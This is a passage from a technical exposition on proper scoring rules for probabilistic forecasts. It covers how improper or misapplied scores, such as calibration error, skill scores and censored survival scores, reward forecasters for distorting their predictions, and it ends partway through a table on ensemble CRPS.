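The logarithmic score can reward forecasters for distorting their densities when a quantity takes only certain values. Suppose a station records temperatures to the nearest tenth of a degree. A forecaster who believes N(0, 1) can squeeze the probability of each reading into a spike 0.001 degrees wide around it. Her density there becomes 100 times higher, and her expected score improves by ln 100, or 4.6, from 1.42 to −3.19. Narrower spikes improve it without limit. She now beats any competitor who reports a smooth density, even though she has learned nothing about the weather.

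Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in April 2005 at a PASCAL workshop in Southampton. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quiñonero Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006) describes the related competition, which tested how well machine learning algorithms made probabilistic predictions. A belief about readings in tenths of a degree has no density, so it lies outside the class on which the score is strictly proper. The problem is therefore not a counterexample to strict propriety. Scoring the probabilities of the possible readings solves it. The CRPS also solves it, because the spikes barely change the probability at or below any threshold.

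Forecasting platforms can also limit the densities themselves. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the platform adds a uniform density of height 0.01 to every forecast to prevent extreme logarithmic scores, and it restricts how sharp a forecast can be. The added density keeps the penalty below about 4.6. If the platform adds it on top of what the forecaster reports, she gets the best expected score by reporting a slightly narrower distribution than she believes, though the effect is small for ordinary forecasts.

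### The energy score for several quantities

A forecast may cover several quantities at once, such as tomorrow's temperatures in two cities. Gneiting and Raftery extend the second form of the CRPS to this case by using the straight-line distance ‖X − y‖ between vectors:

E‖X − y‖^β − ½E‖X − X′‖^β.

This energy score is strictly proper for any exponent β strictly between 0 and 2, as long as the average of ‖X‖^β is finite. For a single quantity with β = 1, it is the CRPS.

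At β = 2 the first term has the same form as the predictive model choice criterion, and subtracting the second removes the variance term. This leaves only the squared error of the mean, so a forecaster can collapse her forecast to its mean without increasing her penalty. The advantage of honest reporting shrinks gradually as β approaches 2. For a normal belief, the honest report's expected penalty is 29% lower than that of a point forecast at the mean if β = 1, but only 3% lower if β = 1.9. Above 2 the score can be improper. With β = 4, a forecaster who believes N(0, 1) expects a penalty of 6 if she reports that belief and 3 if she forecasts exactly 0.

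The energy score is strictly proper, so it penalises a wrong correlation, but only weakly. Suppose the two cities' temperatures each follow N(0, 1) and have a correlation of 0.8. The table shows how much three misreports, each with the correct means, worsen the expected score.

| Misreport | Energy score, β = 1 | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0 | 0.025 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of −0.8 | 0.086 | 3.56 |
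| Both standard deviations doubled | 0.137 | 0.64 |

The energy score penalizes a forecast less for getting the correlation backwards than for doubling the standard deviations. With the logarithmic score, the penalty for the backwards correlation is more than five times the penalty for the doubled standard deviations. Anyone who needs the relationship between the cities, for example to plan for both freezing on the same night, shouldn't rely on the energy score alone.

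The variogram score, which Scheuerer and Hamill proposed in 2015, measures dependence more directly. For each pair of cities, it takes the observed temperature gap raised to some power, subtracts the forecast's average for the same quantity, and squares the difference. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the score is proper but not strictly proper. With two cities, a forecaster can replace her distribution with a single pair of temperatures whose gap, raised to the same power, equals that average, and expect the same score.

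### Tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers extreme values. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that a forecast with completely the wrong tail can come as close as one likes to the best expected score, under any proper score that meets mild integrability conditions. Let Q be the truth and F a distribution with a heavier tail, and let the forecast M be a mixture that gives weight λ to F and 1 − λ to Q. Since M can't score worse than Q when M itself is true,

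λS(M, F) + (1 − λ)S(M, Q) ≤ λS(Q, F) + (1 − λ)S(Q, Q).

Propriety also means that S(M, F) is at least S(F, F). Putting the two together gives

d(M, Q) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) · d(Q, F).

If d(Q, F) is finite, the penalty for reporting M tends to zero as λ does. But however small λ is, the tail of M is essentially the tail of F far enough out.

For example, suppose the true distribution Q is N(0, 1), and the forecast is a mixture with 99.9% of the weight on Q and 0.1% on Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, a bell curve with very heavy tails. The forecast chance of a temperature above 10 degrees is then about one in 200,000, while the true chance is below one in 10²³. This error raises the expected CRPS by about 0.00000002. It raises the expected logarithmic score by at most 0.001, because the mixture's density is never less than 99.9% of the true density. Both expected scores rise, as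 strict propriety requires, but no realistic number of observations would reveal such a small difference in CRPS.

The two scores differ sharply when a forecast's tails are too light. If a forecaster who believes the temperature follows N(0, 1) declares values more than 3 degrees from zero impossible, her expected CRPS rises by less than 0.00001, but her expected logarithmic score becomes infinite. This is a strong argument for the logarithmic score when forecasters might leave out extremes.

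*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) concludes that the average CRPS seems unable to discriminate between forecasts with different tails, no matter how its integral is weighted to emphasise extreme thresholds. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) show in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using a set of proper scores doesn't solve the problem either. Brehmer and Strokorb are less pessimistic about practice, because users often want a high quantile or the average loss beyond it, and suitable scores can assess those.

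Allen and colleagues propose checking the calibration of the tail instead. They set a high threshold and check whether outcomes exceed it as often as the forecasts imply, and whether the sizes of the excesses match the forecasts. Either check alone can miss a fault. In one of their examples, a forecaster gets the overall frequency of extremes exactly right but bases each forecast on irrelevant information, so when an extreme occurs, her forecast badly underestimates how far the outcome exceeds the threshold.

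## Two experiments by Gneiting and Raftery: pressure forecasts and prediction intervals

Gneiting and Raftery found that two improper scores led to almost complete collapse on real weather forecasts, though an improper score can also do little harm in practice. Gneiting and Raftery also ran a simulation with prediction intervals, in which the forecaster states only a range for the outcome.

### Pressure forecasts

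The forecasts came from a University of Washington system for the Pacific Northwest, which ran one weather model five times, each from a different estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Gneiting and Raftery had 16,015 records from January to June 2000. Each record contained five forecasts of sea-level pressure 48 hours ahead and the pressure that observers later measured.

The ensemble was overconfident. The root mean square error of the five runs' average was 3.30 millibars, while the typical standard deviation among the runs was only 2.13 millibars. The errors were 1.55 times as large as the spread. Gneiting and Raftery say this is common, because ensembles capture only some of the sources of uncertainty.

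They turned each record into a normal forecast centred on the average of the five runs, with a standard deviation r times the ensemble's, so the forecast is narrower than the ensemble when r is below 1. They then looked for the r between 0 and 5 that gave the best average score over all the records. The last column of the table shows that r times 2.13 millibars.

| Score | Best r | Typical stated standard deviation (millibars) |
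|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2.41 | 5.1 |
| Quadratic | 2.18 | 4.6 |
| Spherical | 1.84 | 3.9 |
| CRPS | 1.62 | 3.5 |
| Linear | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Probability score, within 1 millibar | 0.02 | 0.04 |

All four strictly proper scores were best when the forecasts were widened. The two improper scores, which reward forecasters for concentrating probability where the outcome is most likely, were best when the spread, already too narrow, was cut by 95% or more. With r = 0.05, a typical 95% interval extends only 0.2 millibars either side of its centre. If the errors were roughly normal, it would contain the outcome about 5% of the time.

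The best r was not exactly zero under either improper score. For the linear score, this is because the sample is finite. As r approaches zero, so does the density at the observed pressure in every record where the centre was even slightly off. As r shrinks, the probability score instead approaches the share of records in which the centre was within 1 millibar of the outcome. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 3.30, that share is 24%, whereas an honest forecast would average only 17%.

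Gneiting and Raftery were choosing a setting for a forecasting system, as any weather centre might. Even though they weren't trying to cheat, an improper score would have led them to remove the uncertainty from the system's forecasts.

### Why the proper scores disagreed

Strictly proper scores can rank forecasts differently when all of them are wrong, as with Du's wide and narrow forecasts. Here the options were normal distributions with a fixed centre and one adjustable multiplier, and the true distribution was probably not among them.

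The logarithmic score gave the highest r. Write e for the error in a record and s for the ensemble's standard deviation. Setting the slope of the average score to zero gives

r² = average of e²/s².

A record in which the five runs nearly agreed but were all wrong can raise this average a lot. If s is 0.3 millibars and e is 3, the record adds 100 to the sum being averaged, while the average is 5.8. Gneiting and Raftery report that their data included a number of cases where the ensemble's variance "implodes", and they attribute the high value of 2.41 to these cases. They prefer the CRPS partly because it is less sensitive to them.

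Some of the widening also comes from having only five runs. Even if the ensemble were ideal, with the runs and the outcome drawn independently from the same normal distribution, its sample standard deviation would be a noisy estimate of the true one, and sometimes far too small. The expected logarithmic score would therefore be best at r = 1.55 and the expected CRPS at about r = 1.1, so an r above 1 is weak evidence of overconfidence on its own. The ratio of errors to spread is better evidence, because it would be 1.10 for the ideal ensemble and was 1.55 for the real one.

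A more flexible forecast removed most of the disagreement between the two scores. In *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues used the same ensemble over the same months. They corrected the bias in the centre, weighted the five runs separately, and set the variance to c + ds², where c and d are fitted constants that can't be negative. A positive c keeps the stated variance from falling close to zero when the runs agree. They fitted this forecast once with the logarithmic score and once with the CRPS, then compared the intervals meant to hold two thirds of the outcomes. For pressure, the logarithmic fit gave intervals only 4% wider (4.92 against 4.71 millibars). In the one-parameter experiment, its standard deviations had been 49% larger. For temperature, the difference in interval width was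 9%.

The flexible forecast could also narrow the ensemble where that was justified, whereas a single multiplier has to widen every forecast or none. In about 28% of the pressure forecasts, the flexible forecast's two-thirds interval was shorter than the range of the five runs, which is nominally also a two-thirds interval.

So the ranking of the four proper scores by r has been shown only for one data set and one restricted family of forecasts. The 16,015 records also carry less information than the same number of independent records would, because they come from at most 182 days and stations on the same day share the same five runs. Gneiting and Raftery give no margins of error for the best values of r, so the gap between 1.62 and 1.84 may be due to chance. The gap between 1.62 and 0.05 is much larger, and a gap like this is expected from the proofs of impropriety whenever errors cluster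 around zero.

### The interval score

Forecasters often give a range instead of a full distribution. A central 95% interval runs from the value with 2.5% of the probability below it to the value with 2.5% above it. In general, write 1 − α for the intended coverage, so α = 0.05 here. For an interval from l to u, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval).

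For a 95% interval, the penalty is the width in degrees plus 40 times the distance from the outcome to the interval, which is zero if the outcome falls inside. A forecaster who believes the temperature follows N(0, 1) and reports −1.96 to 1.96 gets a penalty of 3.92 if the temperature is 1 and 25.5 if it is 2.5. Her expected penalty is 4.68, but it rises to 31.9 if she collapses the interval to "exactly 0".

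To see why honesty is best, suppose she raises the upper end, u, by a tiny amount δ. The extra width always adds δ to her penalty, but it also subtracts 2δ/α whenever the outcome is above u. The two effects balance on average when the chance of an outcome above u is α/2, which is where the upper end should be. The same argument applies to the lower end.

Gneiting and Raftery trace the interval score back to Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. In 1995 Hamill and Wilks used an equivalent score for 50% intervals and wrote that "a strategy for gaming" it "was not obvious". Statnett (2026), Norway's grid operator, uses the interval score to compare forecasts of reserve power flows and calls it strictly proper. This is true for the interval's two endpoints if the forecaster's believed cumulative distribution has no flat stretches, but the score doesn't assess the rest of the distribution.

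Intervals from the pressure forecasts gave another case in which sensible criteria disagree:

| Interval | r at which coverage was as intended | r with the best interval score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.78 | 1.56 |
| 90% | 2.11 | 1.72 |

The intervals covered fewer outcomes than intended at the r with the best interval score, again because there is only one multiplier. Raising r widens each interval in proportion to s, so the average score is best when the records whose outcomes fall outside their intervals account for a share α of the sum of all s values. Records with a very small s miss more often but add little to that sum. Every record counts equally toward coverage, so reaching the intended coverage requires a larger r, which makes the intervals too wide on days when the ensemble's spread was already adequate.

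The CRPS equals the integral of α/2 times the interval score over all α from 0 to 1. The best r for the CRPS must therefore lie within the range of the best values for the individual intervals, and 1.62 does lie between 1.56 and 1.72.

### Gaming coverage and width

The interval score seems unnecessary if one can simply check that 95% intervals cover 95% of outcomes and then prefer the narrowest. Gneiting and Raftery's second experiment shows what goes wrong. They simulated a process in which each value depends on the one before:

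next value = ½X + (1 + ½X)ε,

where X is the current value and ε is a fresh draw from N(0, 1). Given X, the next value is normal with mean ½X and standard deviation |1 + ½X|. If X is 0, the forecast should be N(0, 1). If X is 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 4.

They compared three ways of issuing 95% intervals, which Kabaila and He had studied in 2001. The conditional interval uses the correct distribution given X, so it extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean. The unconditional interval ignores X and always gives the same range, taken from the long-run distribution. It is a collapse to the base rate. The shrinking interval is centred correctly, but if the standard deviation is y it extends

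y√(2 ln(7.36/y))

either side, and it becomes a single point once y reaches 7.36.

The table gives the results over 100,000 forecasts.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Published penalty | Penalty halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 | 4.8 |
| Unconditional | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 | 8.0 |
| Shrinking | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 | 5.3 |

The published penalties are twice what the formula gives, though the error doesn't affect the ranking. For the conditional interval, normally distributed outcomes and an average width of 4.00 imply a penalty of 4.77. An earlier version of the paper from 2004 used a differently scaled score, and its figures convert to 4.8, 7.9 and 5.2.

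Anyone judging by coverage and average width would choose the shrinking interval, since it has the right overall coverage and is the narrowest. It achieves this by covering more than 95% of outcomes on predictable occasions and less than 95% on uncertain ones. It covers 98% of outcomes when the standard deviation is 0.5 but 73% when it is 4, and the user gets no warning that the "95%" interval is less reliable in the second case.

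The trade works because a given coverage takes less width on predictable occasions. Widening an interval slightly adds coverage in proportion to the probability density at its ends, and a narrow distribution has a higher density near its centre than a wide one. For a given overall coverage, the average width is smallest when the density at the ends is the same on every occasion. The formula for the shrinking interval keeps this density at 0.054. Once the standard deviation exceeds 7.36, the density is below 0.054 even at the centre, so the interval has zero width.

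A weather forecaster can use the same trick. Suppose the noon temperature has a standard deviation of 1 degree on 49 days out of 50, and of 10 degrees on the remaining day, when a front may or may not arrive. Honest 95% intervals have an average width of 4.63 degrees. If she gives a single point on the difficult day and slightly wider intervals on the rest, her overall coverage is still 95% and her average width falls to 4.24 degrees. But her expected interval score worsens from 5.5 to 11.0, because her misses on the difficult days are large.

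In the simulation, the shrinking interval was 0.21 narrower on average, but its misses added a penalty of about 1.5 instead of 0.8. Propriety already guaranteed that the conditional interval would have the best expected score, since it came from the true distribution. The simulation shows roughly how large the differences are for one artificial process. It can't show how to rank intervals when all of them are wrong.

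Another remedy is to examine coverage separately for different situations, as a criterion Kabaila proposed in 1999 does. Gneiting and Raftery argue that proper scores are simpler, more general and more rigorous. More recently, Bach (2025), in *A Convex Loss Function for Set Prediction with Optimal Trade-offs*, proposes a loss for training models to predict sets of values. It balances the size of each set against its coverage in each situation. Statnett's forecast errors also vary with conditions, and it reports coverage and average width alongside the interval score. That seems sensible, because these figures help forecasters explain a bad score, though they can't replace the score itself.

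### The Casella–Hwang–Robert paradox

Statisticians had already met an interval that shrinks when uncertainty is greatest. Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, examined the usual way of combining width and coverage into one loss:

c × (width) − 1 if the interval contains the true value, and c × (width) if it doesn't,

where c is a positive constant. The paradox, which Gneiting and Raftery credit to J. O. Berger, concerns the mean of a normal population with unknown standard deviation. The textbook answer is Student's t interval, which gets wider as the data become more scattered. Under this loss, an interval that shrinks to the sample mean when the scatter is greatest does better than the textbook one. Casella and colleagues called it "a disconcerting rule" and concluded that the fault lay with the loss.

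Under the loss, the best report is the set of values whose believed density is above c. For a normal belief and c = 0.054, this set is the shrinking interval from the simulation. A forecaster who reports it isn't misreporting under this loss, which rewards reporting that set rather than a 95% interval.

Rice, Lumley and Szpiro (2008), in *Trading Bias for Precision*, follow Berger in attributing the paradox to the scale of the loss's two terms. The penalty for width can grow without limit, but the reward for containing the true value never exceeds 1, so a very uncertain forecaster does best to give up on containing it. They also object that the loss penalizes a near miss as much as a distant one, which makes little sense when getting closer to the truth is useful.

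Casella and colleagues kept the all-or-nothing reward and changed the penalty for width. In *Asymptotically heavier tailed distributions*, an online note about the paper, madhadron reports that they replaced c times the width with an increasing function of it that levels off at 1. If the penalty could rise above 1, a forecaster could still gain by giving up. If it levelled off below 1, a forecaster could report the whole number line and always receive more reward than penalty. The function must also approach 1 slowly enough, a requirement they expressed as a condition on its tail.

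Gneiting and Raftery instead changed the reward to the interval score, in which the penalty for a miss grows with its distance from the interval. The width and the penalty are then in the same units, and doubling the uncertainty doubles the best width. Rice and colleagues get the same loss, up to a constant factor, by adding α times half the width to the distance of the miss. The intended coverage must be fixed in advance. Gneiting and Raftery accept this because they think intervals can be compared meaningfully only if they have equal coverage or equal width.

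Rice and colleagues also prove that if a forecaster reports only her variance, no score can make the true variance her only best report. When she is certain that the outcome will be y, her variance is zero, so for honesty to be a best policy, a report of zero must score at least as well as any other when y occurs. This holds for every y, so zero is a best report however unsure she is. The result does not apply to the interval score, because the two endpoints give a location as well as a width.

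## Calibration error, ranking measures and skill scores

The shrinking interval had the right coverage because its errors on different occasions cancelled out. Other popular measures also let errors cancel, or leave out part of the forecast, and each permits or rewards a particular kind of misreport.

### Expected calibration error

The most common calibration measure in machine learning is the expected calibration error. To compute it for rain forecasts, one sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin, one compares the average forecast with the share of days on which it rained. The error is the weighted average of the differences:

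ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |f_m − p_m|,

where n is the total number of forecasts, n_m is the number in bin m, f_m is the frequency of rain in that bin, and p_m is the average forecast there.

Suppose half of all days have a 90% chance of rain and the other half have a 10% chance, and a forecaster can tell them apart. If she reports these chances, her calibration error is zero in the long run and her expected Brier score is 0.09. If she says 50% every day, her calibration error is still zero in the long run, because it rains on half the days, but her expected Brier score worsens to 0.25. Calibration error therefore doesn't penalize her for collapsing her forecasts to the base rate. In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) use a forecaster who always reports the base rate to argue that calibration measures should play no part in judging a finished system.

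In a finite sample, collapsing her forecasts can even lower a forecaster's expected calibration error. Over 100 days, 50 of each kind, the honest forecaster expects an error of about 0.033, because chance makes the frequency of rain differ a little from the forecast in each bin. If she says 50% every day, she expects only 0.024, because extra rain on one kind of day can cancel missing rain on the other. More generally, if she knows the average of her beliefs over any set of days in advance, reporting that average every day never gives a higher calibration error than honesty, whatever the weather does, because the absolute value of an average difference can't exceed the average of the absolute differences.

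The bins hide other errors too. If one bin covers 80–90%, a forecaster with equally many 82% days and 88% days can swap the two forecasts without changing her calibration error. With more than two categories, the usual version of calibration error uses only the probability of the most likely category. A forecaster who correctly gives rain 60% can then divide the other 40% between snow and dry weather in any way without changing her calibration error.

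### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

A proper score also takes account of how well the forecasts separate different cases. Let Q_P be the distribution of outcomes on the occasions when the forecaster reports P, and let Q̄ be the overall distribution of outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel split the expected score into three parts:

expected score = E d(P, Q_P) − E d(Q̄, Q_P) + H(Q̄),

where E is the average over her reports. The first term is miscalibration, the cost of stating P when the outcomes follow Q_P. The second is resolution, which is large if outcomes differ a lot between one report and another. The third is uncertainty, the expected score of someone who always reports the base rate, and no forecaster can change it.

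When she reports P, her expected score is H(Q_P) + d(P, Q_P). Someone who reports Q̄ on the same occasions has expected score H(Q_P) + d(Q̄, Q_P), which averages to H(Q̄) over all occasions. The average of H(Q_P) is therefore H(Q̄) − E d(Q̄, Q_P), and substituting this into her average expected score gives the formula.

The table applies this to the Brier score for the two kinds of day. The uncertainty is 0.25 in every row.

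| Reports on the two kinds of day | Calibration error | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% (honest) | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The constant 50% forecast has a lower calibration error than both the overconfident and the underconfident forecast, even though it is the least useful of the three.

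The calibration error resembles the miscalibration term, but it uses the absolute distance |f − p|. For a yes-or-no event this is the total variation distance, which is not the divergence of any proper score. Ferrer and Ramos show this in another way, using a property that all such divergences share. If a forecaster must give the same report on several days, her average proper score is best when she reports the mean of the days' probabilities, so the average divergence must also be lowest at the mean. Suppose the chances of rain on three days are 10%, 10% and 70%, with a mean of 30%. The average absolute distance is 0.27 from a report of 30% but only 0.20 from a report of 10%, so the property fails. The average squared distance is lower at the mean, at 0.08 from 30% and 0.12 from 10%. Squaring the differences in the calibration error turns it into the miscalibration term of the Brier score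 for the binned forecasts.

The terms are harder to estimate from data than to define. If no two forecasts are identical, each has only one outcome, and a naive calculation gives every forecaster perfect resolution. Ferrer and Ramos recommend fitting a correction to the forecasts on separate data and measuring how much it improves a proper score. If the improvement is large, developers know that their system needs recalibrating. To choose between systems, Ferrer and Ramos would use the proper score alone, which seems right because it already penalizes miscalibration. In one of their simulations, an overconfident classifier had a better Brier score than a perfectly calibrated one that worked with noisier data.

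### What carries over from one proper score to another

Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that the miscalibration term of any bounded proper score is at most a constant times the square root of the Brier score's. So the others shrink to zero whenever the Brier term does. The result fails for the logarithmic score, which is unbounded. If a forecaster says 0% for an event that happens one time in a thousand, her Brier miscalibration is one in a million, but her logarithmic miscalibration is infinite.

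Calibration has some value for decisions. Suppose a gardener treats each frost forecast as the true probability and acts on it. Foster and Hart show that the miscalibration term of the score built from her losses equals her regret, which is how much lower her losses would have been if she had chosen the best fixed action for each stated probability. Calibrated forecasts leave her with no regret, but they may be too vague to protect her plants. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run without knowledge of the weather, whatever the outcomes, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

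Guarantees about resolution don't carry over in the same way. Foster and Hart work with "refinement", which is uncertainty minus resolution, or the score that remains once a forecaster has fixed her calibration. They say that one forecaster "calibeats" another if her whole score is at least as good as the other's refinement. Their counterexample has two perfectly calibrated forecasters and ten days:

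- Forecaster B says 20% on five days, one of them rainy, and 80% on the other five, four of them rainy.
- Forecaster C says 100% on two rainy days, 0% on two dry days, and 50% on the remaining six, three of them rainy.

C has a better Brier score than B, 0.15 against 0.16, so C calibeats B. Under the spherical score, B is slightly ahead, at −0.8246 to C's −0.8243. The spherical score gives more weight than the Brier score does to decisions with thresholds near 50%, and C's six vague forecasts don't help with those decisions.

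C had also ignored useful information. Of the six vague days, B had said 20% on three, which were all dry, and 80% on the other three, which were all wet. Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster who is calibrated within every combination of her own forecast and her rival's does at least as well as the rival under every bounded proper score.

### Hamill's forecaster

The climatological forecaster's vague forecasts produced a flat histogram of the probability integral transform. Thomas Hamill showed in 2001 that the histogram can also be flat when every forecast is wrong.

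Gneiting and colleagues included Hamill's example in their simulation, where the outcome follows N(μ, 1). The forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One reports N(μ + ½, 1), another N(μ − ½, 1), and the third N(μ, 1.69). The first two students' forecasts are biased and the third's are too wide. Outcomes land too often in the tails of the biased forecasts and too often in the middle of the wide ones, so the two faults almost cancel in the histogram. For every quantile of the forecast, the share of outcomes below it is within 0.32 percentage points of the correct value. Even with 10,000 forecasts, chance can move such a share by about half a percentage point.

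The average of all the forecast distributions has variance 2.40, while the overall distribution of outcomes has variance 2, so comparing them would expose the fault. But the climatological forecaster passes that check too. The expected logarithmic score separates all three forecasters, and Hamill's, at 1.52, falls between the ideal and the climatological one. Weather centres use a similar histogram for ensembles, based on where the outcome ranks among the members. Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* warns in its abstract that unreliable ensembles can produce a flat histogram.

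### Area under the ROC curve

Some measures depend only on how forecasts are ranked, not on whether they are calibrated. Suppose a user acts whenever the forecast chance of rain exceeds some threshold. Her hit rate is the share of rainy days on which she acts, and her false alarm rate is the share of dry days on which she acts. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen rainy day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry day, counting ties as half. A larger area is better, and a constant forecast scores 0.5.

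The area depends only on the order of the forecasts. With the two kinds of day, the honest forecaster's area is 0.90. It stays the same if she reports 99.9% and 0.1%, or 51% and 49%. It also stays the same if she divides every forecast by 100 and reports 0.9% and 0.1%, although her Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.49.

Forecasters can therefore push every probability as close to 0 or 1 as they like without changing the area under the ROC curve, as long as they keep the order. Complete collapse usually lowers the area because it creates ties. Suppose there are equal numbers of days with chances of 90%, 60%, 40% and 10%. Honest forecasts give an area of 0.825, and so do reports of 99.9%, 99%, 1% and 0.1%. Rounding them all to 100% or 0% lowers the area to 0.75.

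Collapsing to the base rate also lowers the area under the ROC curve, so the area seems to complement the calibration error. A forecaster who ranks days exactly by their true chances, and is calibrated at every value she states, must be reporting the true chances. But real forecasters fall short on both measures. Ferrer and Ramos object that if one system has the lower calibration error and another ranks cases better, the two numbers don't show which to choose.

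### Skill scores

Some places and seasons have more predictable weather than others, so raw scores from different places are hard to compare. Meteorologists often report a skill score instead, which measures improvement over a reference forecast, usually the base rate:

skill = (S_ref − S) / (S_ref − S_perfect).

Here S, S_ref and S_perfect are the average penalties of the forecaster, the reference and a perfect forecast. For the Brier score, S_perfect is zero and the formula becomes 1 − S/S_ref. A perfect forecast gets 1, the reference gets 0, and higher is better.

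Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. This is because skill scores divide by S_ref, which depends on the outcomes. The division gives some outcomes more weight, so the forecaster scores best by exaggerating their probabilities, as with the score that counted frosty nights more heavily.

Suppose the base rate of rain is 20% and a forecaster believes today's chance is 50%. The reference forecast has a penalty of 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it doesn't. If the scorer computes a skill score for today alone, an error on a dry day counts 16 times as much as the same error on a rainy day, so her best report is about 6%.

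If the scorer instead divides her total penalty over many days by the reference's total, today's weather has less effect on the divisor. With ten days, if she believes the chance is 20% on each of the other nine, her best report for today is 37%. With a hundred days, it is 49%. This agrees with Murphy's 1973 finding that skill scores for individual forecasts can encourage a lot of hedging, whereas those for collections generally encourage only a little. He also showed that the collective score is approximately strictly proper for collections of about 100 forecasts or more.

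Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, point out that the Brier skill score stays proper if the scorer estimates the base rate π from separate data and uses the fixed number π(1 − π) as S_ref. Using the sample's own base rate makes the skill score improper, except in the limit of a large sample.

Some meteorologists wanted all constant forecasts to get the same expected score, because none shows any skill. No proper score that averages separate penalties for each forecast can have this property. If it rains on 20% of days, for instance, a strictly proper score must give a better expected score to someone who always says 20% than to someone who always says 60%.

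### Survival analysis

Survival analysis predicts the time until an event, such as a patient's death. Studies often end while some patients are still alive, so researchers know only that those patients survived beyond a certain time. This is called right-censoring, and standard scores need adapting to handle it. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* that several popular adaptations are improper.

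According to *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022), survival researchers have traditionally relied on concordance indices, which assess how well a model ranks patients. Unlike the ROC area, the time-dependent version can reward a misreport. It takes a patient who dies at some time and another who is still under observation, and checks whether the model gave the first a lower chance of surviving to that time. Rindt and colleagues show that, with two groups of patients, the highest-scoring report gives the lower survival chance to whichever group has the higher death rate among those still alive. This ranking can be wrong, because a group with many early deaths and few later ones may still have the lower true chance of long survival after its death rate has fallen below the other group's. In a sample of 1,000 patients, a false model built on this principle had a concordance of 0.749, while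 the true model had 0.541 (higher is better).

The continuous ranked probability score also went wrong when researchers adapted it. *Countdown Regression* (2018) introduced a version called the survival-CRPS and described it as proper. For a forecast with cumulative distribution F, the penalty is

∫ F(t)² dt up to the last observed time z, plus ∫ (1 − F(t))² dt after z if the patient died at z.

Suppose every patient's follow-up ends at time c. Patients who die earlier still add a penalty for any probability that the forecast puts after c, but no patient adds a penalty for a forecast of too few survivors there. Rindt and colleagues note that the forecast with the lowest expected penalty therefore has everyone dead by c. For example, suppose survival times are spread evenly between 0 and 10 years and the study ends after five. The honest forecast has an expected penalty of 1.04. A forecaster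 who says that the surviving half will all die at exactly five years has an expected penalty of only 0.83, so she gains by collapsing half of her distribution to a point.

The Brier score for censored data has a less obvious fault. It scores forecasts of whether each patient survives to a fixed time, and gives extra weight to the patients the study followed, to make up for those it lost. The score is proper if the weights are correct, but researchers usually estimate them from all patients together. Suppose that, apart from deaths, a study keeps track of 60% of all patients for five years but only 40% of smokers, and that any smokers who die do so before the study loses anyone. Surviving smokers then get too little weight. If their true chance of survival is 50%, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 40%. Rindt and colleagues found that this version, its average over time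 and the corresponding logarithmic scores could all favour a false model. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the weights, not to the Brier score itself.

The censored version of the logarithmic score is proper if censoring is unrelated to survival among patients with the same characteristics. For a patient who dies, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the time of death. For a patient still alive when follow-up ends, it is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability of surviving beyond that point. In the examples of Rindt and colleagues, the true model always had the best score.

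Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, repair the other scores by censoring the forecast in the same way as the data before scoring it. If follow-up ends at c, the second integral in the survival-CRPS then stops at c, and forecasters no longer gain by moving predicted deaths earlier. If follow-up times vary, they average the score over the times at which follow-up could have ended, which requires a good estimate of the censoring distribution. Even then, the score is strictly proper only over the period that the study can observe, so two forecasts that differ only after the longest possible follow-up get the same score.

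## Scoring a forecast from a small number of samples

A weather centre can't write down its full predictive distribution for tomorrow's temperature. It has only an ensemble, the limited number of temperatures its model runs produce. People often compute the CRPS as if this sample were the whole forecast, which restores some of the incentive to collapse the forecast that a strictly proper score is supposed to remove.

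For members x₁ to x_M, the plain ensemble CRPS is

(1/M) Σ_j |x_j − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σ_j Σ_k |x_j − x_k|.

The score is the members' average distance from the outcome minus half the average distance between members. The second average covers M² pairs, including M that pair a member with itself and so have zero distance. Two independent draws from a continuous distribution almost never coincide, so including these zeros makes the average understate the spread. On average, the forecaster gets only 1 − 1/M of the credit for spread that she would get for the full distribution, which is half with two members and 98% with fifty.

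### The best spread for a small ensemble

Suppose the temperature follows N(0, 1) and the members are independent draws from N(0, s²). With c = 1 − 1/M, the expected score is

√(2/π) · √(1 + s²) − cs/√π.

Setting its slope to zero gives √2 · s/√(1 + s²) = c, and squaring and rearranging gives

s² = c²/(2 − c²).

The best spread is below 1 for every finite ensemble.

| Members | Best s | Expected score if s = 1 | Expected score at the best s |
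|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.128 | 0.798 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.846 | 0.746 |
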